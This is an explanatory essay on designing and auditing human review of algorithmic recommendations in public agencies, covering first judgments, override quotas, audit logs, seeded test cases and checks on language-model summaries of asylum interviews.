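Colorado's new rules give organisations a reason to record what reviewers looked at. An agency must also decide what reviewers see first, what they have to write down and how much time they get. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most of these experiments use artificial checking tasks. Participants rarely have a backlog or a manager, so a measure that helps them may help less in a benefits office.

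### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

The reviewer of Mara's rent claim could read her file and record "pay" or "refuse" before seeing her 58 points on the screen. The software would lock this first judgment. The reviewer would then see the recommendation and could still make a different final decision.

A locked first judgment lets the agency pick out the cases in which the reviewer and the algorithm first disagreed, the only ones that can show reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. For ratings on a scale, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* discusses a finer measure called weight of advice:

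weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (recommendation − first rating)

If an officer first rates a danger at 4 out of 10, sees the algorithm's 8 and settles on 7, the officer has moved 3 of the 4 points toward the algorithm's rating, so the weight given to its advice is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely.

People also seem less likely to adopt a system's wrong answers if they don't see them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, the kind an automated system would pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate where the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question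 without seeing the model's answers.

A reviewer's first judgment offers less protection once they have seen the advice. In the experiment on cited advice, physicians first answered alone, yet most of those who were right then followed wrong advice that came with a citation. Recording a first judgment may therefore be more useful for detecting deference than for preventing it.

The main drawback of asking reviewers for a first judgment is that it takes time, because they have to read every file properly before they get any help from the algorithm. Some will enter a quick guess, or guess the algorithm's output, as Allegheny's screeners may have learned to do. A city could reduce the time needed by asking for a first judgment in only one case in ten, chosen at random by the software.

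### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend action in immigration enforcement. Critics have reported that officials must write down a reason for rejecting its recommendation but not for accepting it. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, a summary of an August 2025 complaint, alleges more generally that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

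Outsiders can't easily check how the current screens work. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of its documents on the IPIC tool to protect immigration controls. The ICO's decision describes IPIC as part of the Home Office's Business Rules programme, so the tool probably applies fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi 2026) still listed it in October 2026 among the tools the Home Office was testing or using.

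If the report about IPIC is right, rejecting a recommendation takes reviewers more effort than accepting it. The same imbalance made people correct fewer mistakes in the data-labelling experiment. Asking reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject removes this imbalance.

Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides adds work, because acceptances are so common. In the invented office with 10,000 recommendations a year, writing for two minutes per case takes about 17 hours for the 500 overrides and about 317 hours for the 9,500 acceptances. Many of the reasons for acceptances will be stock phrases. A question such as "Which document did you check?" is harder to answer without opening the file than "Why do you agree?" The city could also ask for a full reason in a random tenth of cases, chosen before the reviewer decides, and for one line in the rest.

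### Explanations and misplaced reliance

Experiments give only limited support for the idea that explaining a score helps reviewers spot a wrong refusal. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people received suggestions from an AI, first alone and then with an aid such as an explanation or a question to make them reflect. Showing how confident the AI was helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Asking them about their own confidence made little difference. Users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

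More detail can also make people trust a system more than its performance justifies. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a display that broke the AI's advice into steps. The display helped in some hard tasks where the advice was misleading, but people's increased trust did not match the AI's performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the display people use to check AI agents' work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

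These results support using explanations that a reviewer can check against the file. "Refused because the score is below 60" gives Mara's reviewer nothing to verify. "Income €1,050, average of the last three payslips" lets the reviewer open the payslips and ask whether an average is fair to someone whose hours vary. But such detail can make a false figure look convincing, so an agency should test any explanation on wrong recommendations as well as right ones before adopting it.

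### A second reviewer

Suppose each reviewer catches 25% of wrong recommendations. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together catch 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and copies it, the rate stays at 25%. Skitka's two-person crews, who worked side by side, made as many errors as people working alone.

Many offices design their second check in a way that makes it easy to copy the first decision. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a government control office in Brazil where the responsible official reviewed each AI-drafted document and the head of the unit then validated it. A manager who trusts the official has little reason to start again from the source material. A second reviewer adds more if they decide without seeing the first decision.

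Agencies also use a second signature to prevent corruption, since a briber then has to win over two people. However, people may find it easier to do wrong together. *Easier together* used games with the same payoffs to compare bribery, which takes two people, with embezzlement, which one person can commit alone. Participants were more willing to take part in bribery, apparently because they shared the responsibility. Laboratory games that require two people to approve a corrupt act have had mixed results. A second reviewer is at least harder to recruit in advance if the software picks that person at random after the first decision.

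Reviewing every case twice would roughly double the cost, so an agency could reserve the second review for large payments and a random sample of other cases.

### Time and workload

A reviewer with a seven-hour day and a target of 60 claims has seven minutes for each. If a careful check takes 15 minutes and a quick approval takes three, even a well-trained reviewer can check only 20 claims carefully and must quickly approve the other 40 to meet the target.

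Targets for completed cases also discourage officials from overriding the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers whose managers count completed cases have real authority only if overriding does not harm their careers. The city could instead measure reviewers on the accuracy of a sample of their decisions, or count an override as more work than an acceptance. It could also disable the "approve" button for the first five minutes, but reviewers could do something else while they wait.

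The evidence on workload is mostly indirect, such as the Spanish report that police relied more on the automatic score during the pandemic. But the staffing needed to lighten it can be calculated. If every claim got 15 minutes, each reviewer would handle 28 a day instead of 60, so the city would have to hire about twice as many reviewers or accept longer waits for rent money.

A cheaper option is to review fewer cases but review each one properly. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If Mara's city sends only scores between 50 and 70 for review, reviewers will have time for close cases such as hers, but they will never see a family whose score is 20 because a clerk mistyped its income. Reviewing a few random cases from outside that range would help catch such mistakes.

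### Training on known errors

Training reviewers on real cases with known errors gives them practice at finding errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends it, but the evidence is limited. Teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds of error. The child-protection teams in Colorado received their training and the scores together, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

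Training that shows reviewers only the algorithm's errors could cause algorithm aversion, as watching a model make mistakes did in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The training should therefore also include surprising recommendations that turned out to be right, and tell reviewers how often the algorithm is wrong. Someone must also update the training cases whenever the algorithm changes, or reviewers will learn to look for faults it no longer has.

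### Quotas and the housing study

Some agencies limit how often officials may override, as Virginia does with its 15% guideline for pretrial officers. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how a well-meaning official should use a limited number of overrides. The official should override only if

gain from overriding now > value of saving that override for later

The value of saving an override is how much more the official could achieve in the remaining cases by having it. This value is lower when the official has more overrides left.

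Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two claims to decide, and the algorithm has an even chance of being wrong about each. If every correction is worth €100, saving the override for the second claim is worth €50 on average, so the reviewer should correct an error in the first. Now suppose that one wrong recommendation in 100 would make a family homeless, and that preventing this is worth €20,000. The average correction is then worth €299, and saving the override is worth about €150. If the algorithm makes an ordinary €100 error on the first claim, the reviewer should knowingly leave it uncorrected.

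Multiplying all the gains by ten would not change these choices, because both sides of the comparison would grow by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of cases. How long an official waits depends on whether a few cases matter far more than the rest.

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers placed homeless households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the usual placement rule, and counted each departure from it as an override. Unlike the overrides in the other cases, these were not rejections of an algorithm's recommendation, because the caseworkers never received one.

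| Condition | Change in the odds of an override |
|---|---|
| About 4 more households than usual left transitional housing in the past week | 19% lower for moving a household down to shelter; 10% higher for moving one up (weak evidence) |
| About 6 more households than usual left shelter in the past week | 16% higher for moving a household down; 16% lower for moving one up |
| Monday, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 24% higher overall |
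| Weekend, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 24% lower overall |
| December, compared with October, when the fiscal year starts | 41% lower overall |

When places of one kind opened, caseworkers overrode more often towards that kind and less often away from it, so the total override rate hardly changed. The peaks on Mondays and in October fit a model in which officials use overrides early because waiting is unlikely to bring a much more important case. But households may also be in worse condition after waiting through a weekend, and budgets reset in October. Pokharel and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

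St. Louis had no formal quota, so the study does not test one. In the model, however, a fixed quota can stop honest reviewers from correcting errors they have found, and it makes an applicant's chances depend on how much of the quota remains. On the same evidence, Mara might get her rent money in the first week of the quota period but be refused in the last.

A limit on overrides makes more sense where most overrides are mistakes, as Angelova and colleagues found with bail judges, but it also restricts the better judges. An agency could use the 15% figure as a signal to examine a sample of the official's overrides, excluding emergencies from the count. Before treating a sudden rise in overrides as suspicious, it should also check whether places opened.

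A minimum quota for rejections would be no better, because a reviewer who had to reject 5% of recommendations to look independent would sometimes have to reject good ones.

### What an audit needs to record

Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that audits of anti-fraud tools should test how examiners use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate. An auditor can do this only with a log that follows each case from data entry to decision. For Mara's claim it might look like this:

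| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and version of the algorithm | 58 points, refuse; version 3 |
| Changes to the data | Clerk changed income from €980 to €1,050 (three-month average); score fell from 73 to 58 |
| Reviewer and method of assignment | Reviewer 14, random draw |
| First judgment | Pay |
| Time spent and documents opened | 11 minutes; payslips, employer's letter |
| Final decision and reason | Pay; hours fall next month |

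The second row shows the reviewer a choice they would otherwise not see. The log must keep both the old and new values, along with the name of the person who made the change. Reviewers cannot use the log to detect a figure that was false from the start, which is why officials in Colombia could leave records that looked in order.

Letting staff correct data and recording every correction is safer than forbidding changes, because locked data can do serious harm. In October 2024, the UK Home Office introduced a border system in which staff could no longer correct records themselves and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that wrong information led officers to detain people for additional checks. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to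 make the changes.

Auditors can use the log to decide where to look first. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who approve cases too fast to have checked them, or who never override. Speed is the better signal, since nobody can read a 40-page file in 20 seconds. But reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else. An official who never overrides may just have had an accurate algorithm and few cases.

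*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who must justify the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that the same public body may both justify and scrutinise the assessment. That would be risky in an office like Toamasina's, where staff with access to the system seem to have sold assignments. An outside auditor should hold a copy of the log that the agency's IT staff cannot edit.

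### Seeded test cases

The auditor next seeds the real caseload with test cases whose recommendations are known to be wrong. The auditor can make these by taking closed claims with well-established answers, changing the names and introducing an error. The software must stop decisions on test cases from taking effect. Managers should tell reviewers that the tests exist, but not which cases they are.

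Suppose reviewers catch 25 of 100 planted errors. The detection rate is 25%, but another hundred cases might have given a somewhat different result. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) = 0.25 ± 0.085

The true rate at which reviewers catch errors of this kind is therefore likely between roughly 17% and 34%. Halving that range would take four times as many test cases. If reviewers catch 35 of 100 the following year, the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

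The results are even weaker evidence about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each see ten of the planted errors and have a 25% chance of catching each one, there is a 44% chance that at least one reviewer catches none. A manager who punished that person would probably be punishing them for bad luck.

An audit also has to count false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but also objected to 10% of correct outputs. If reviewers in the invented office did the same with 10,000 recommendations, 800 of them wrong, and overrode every recommendation they objected to, they would correct 352 errors and create 920 new ones. The auditor therefore needs to include cases with correct recommendations and check those in the same way.

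The kind of errors an auditor plants affects the result as much as the number does. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so an agency could raise its detection rate by planting more obvious mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gave 20 people material with eight planted defects. Five were visible in the text, and the other three could be found only by checking a claim against its evidence. The researchers counted a defect as caught only if the person's own words pointed to it. An auditor should be as strict, because a reviewer who rejects a case for a reason unrelated to the planted error has missed that error.

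### Deciding a sample again

Seeded cases only measure whether reviewers catch errors that the auditor thought of. To find other errors, the auditor samples real cases and has experienced officials decide them again without seeing the recommendation, the first decision or the reviewer's name. Overrides are rare, so the auditor samples a larger share of them than of other cases.

| | Cases in the year | Decided again | Officials disagree | Estimated errors in the year |
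|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,500 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 570 |
| Overridden | 500 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 300 |

Officials disagreed with 132 of the 400 sampled decisions, or 33%, but that figure overstates the error rate because half the sample consists of overrides. Scaling each row up to the full year gives about 870 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 8.7%.

The second row is enough to judge whether review helps, because accepted recommendations would have been the same without a reviewer. In this sample, 40% of overrides were corrections. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be about 33% to 47%, so review probably added a net 30 to 170 errors over the year. The first row shows how many mistakes reviewers left in place.

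The officials who re-decide the sampled cases can also be wrong, so a panel should settle any case in which they disagree with the original decision. Where later events show who was right, auditors can also compare outcomes, as researchers did with bail decisions. For a few cases, someone should check the data at its source, for instance by calling the employer, because rereading the file would not reveal a misreported income.

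### Looking for favours and silent changes

The auditor can count overrides for each pair of reviewer and beneficiary, including any landlord or adviser who handles many claims. Suppose reviewers override 5% of recommendations on average, but one reviewer has overridden 9 of the 40 that involved a particular housing adviser, where the average rate would give two. Chance alone would produce nine or more in about one in 8,000 such pairs, so even in an office with 1,000 pairs the result deserves a closer look.

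There may be a good reason for it, such as the adviser specialising in people with irregular incomes, whom the algorithm often misjudges. If so, other reviewers should also override more often for that adviser's clients, and the officials who decide those nine cases again should mostly agree with the first reviewer. This test examines what reviewers do with their cases. The pairing test from Toamasina should accompany it, because a dishonest broker or adviser may first need to reach a reviewer who will cooperate.

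The agency should keep a separate log of changes to the algorithm, recording the date, the reason and who approved each one. Before a change takes effect, the agency should run last month's cases through both versions and record how many recommendations differ. Such a comparison would have shown the effect at once when immigration officials removed "release" from their tool. Running a fixed set of old cases every night would also reveal accidental changes, such as a database query that starts to return zeros.

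A public register of algorithms does not give enough detail for designing or auditing human review. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide welfare claims. Eight participants from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups mapped how the tool worked in practice. They identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including that the system's performance could decline and that people could be unable to contest wrong decisions.

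### When the measures conflict

Making overrides easier reduces deference but also makes it easier for dishonest reviewers to do favours. If Mara's city lets a reviewer approve a refused claim with one click, honest reviewers will correct more mistakes, but a corrupt one can sell approvals more quickly. Requiring a supervisor's consent has the opposite effect. The city could let reviewers act alone on ordinary claims and check a sample of their decisions afterwards, while requiring a second, randomly chosen reviewer for unusually large payments. It would then be accepting some small-scale cheating in return for fewer wrong refusals.

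Heavy monitoring can make honest officials comply with the algorithm even when they think it is wrong. The sampling plan above has this fault, because it selects 40% of overrides for a second look but only 2% of acceptances. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, a reviewer who is unsure about a claim is safer accepting the algorithm's output than overriding it.

Auditors can reduce this pressure in two ways. They can report results for the whole office and investigate individuals only when there are signs of dishonesty, such as the nine overrides for one adviser. Or they can sample both kinds of decision at the same rate, which is fairer but leaves fewer overrides to study. At a rate of 4%, the audit would still cover 400 cases, but only 20 would be overrides.

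Training staff on errors that past reviewers missed helps honest reviewers find similar ones, but it also teaches dishonest clerks which false entries are likely to pass. An agency can share the kinds of mistakes it found while keeping secret which checks it will run next.

### Reviewing text that a language model drafted

A growing number of officials review text, which is harder to check than a score. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that research on over-reliance has mainly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. An interview summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out the one event that matters.

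Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review of text written by a language model is often incoherent. An algorithm that produces a risk score does one narrow task and the official adds context, but a language model that writes an analysis does the official's own job. To find a mistake, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out from the sources, which means doing the work the model was supposed to save. The model's stated reasons help little, because they may not reflect what produced the text. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is better evidence, and to prefer narrower tools where they can do the job.

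In 2024 the UK Home Office tested a tool that used a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without the tool.

Those results are weak evidence that caseworkers can catch bad summaries. Technical specialists had checked every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the caseworkers never had to find those errors. The evaluators looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced them. People are poor judges of whether a tool has influenced them, as in the case of the practitioner who first dismissed a tool's warning flags and then followed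 them. The normal quality of decisions was also a low standard to match, since only 52% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's own standards in 2024, according to Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*.

The pilot summaries gave no transcript references for their points, so anyone checking a point had to search the transcript for it. Open Rights Group says caseworkers are not required to compare the output with the original. A legal opinion reported by the immigration law site EIN objects that such tools write new text for the decision-maker instead of indexing the existing evidence.

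If a summary says that soldiers arrested the applicant in March and gives a page number, a caseworker can confirm it in seconds, so Relins and Birks overstate their case if they mean that every useful check requires repeating the work. Their argument is much stronger for omissions, because a caseworker cannot use page references to find a fact that the summary leaves out.

Omissions seem to be hard for software to find too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Combining several tools could help an agency check its drafts, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would take up caseworkers' time.

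To guard against omissions, caseworkers could answer a few questions from the transcript, such as what the applicant fears and who threatened them, before they see the summary. This takes time, but less than writing a summary. The agency should also delete important facts from some test summaries and count how often caseworkers notice.

If a second official read a random one in ten transcripts in full, most of the time saved by the summaries would remain. The Home Office's figures imply that reviewing a transcript without a summary takes about 72 minutes, so the check would add an average of about seven minutes per case and leave 16 of the 23 minutes saved. The sample would show how often summaries mislead caseworkers, but applicants in the other nine in ten cases would still depend on a caseworker who might have read only the summary.
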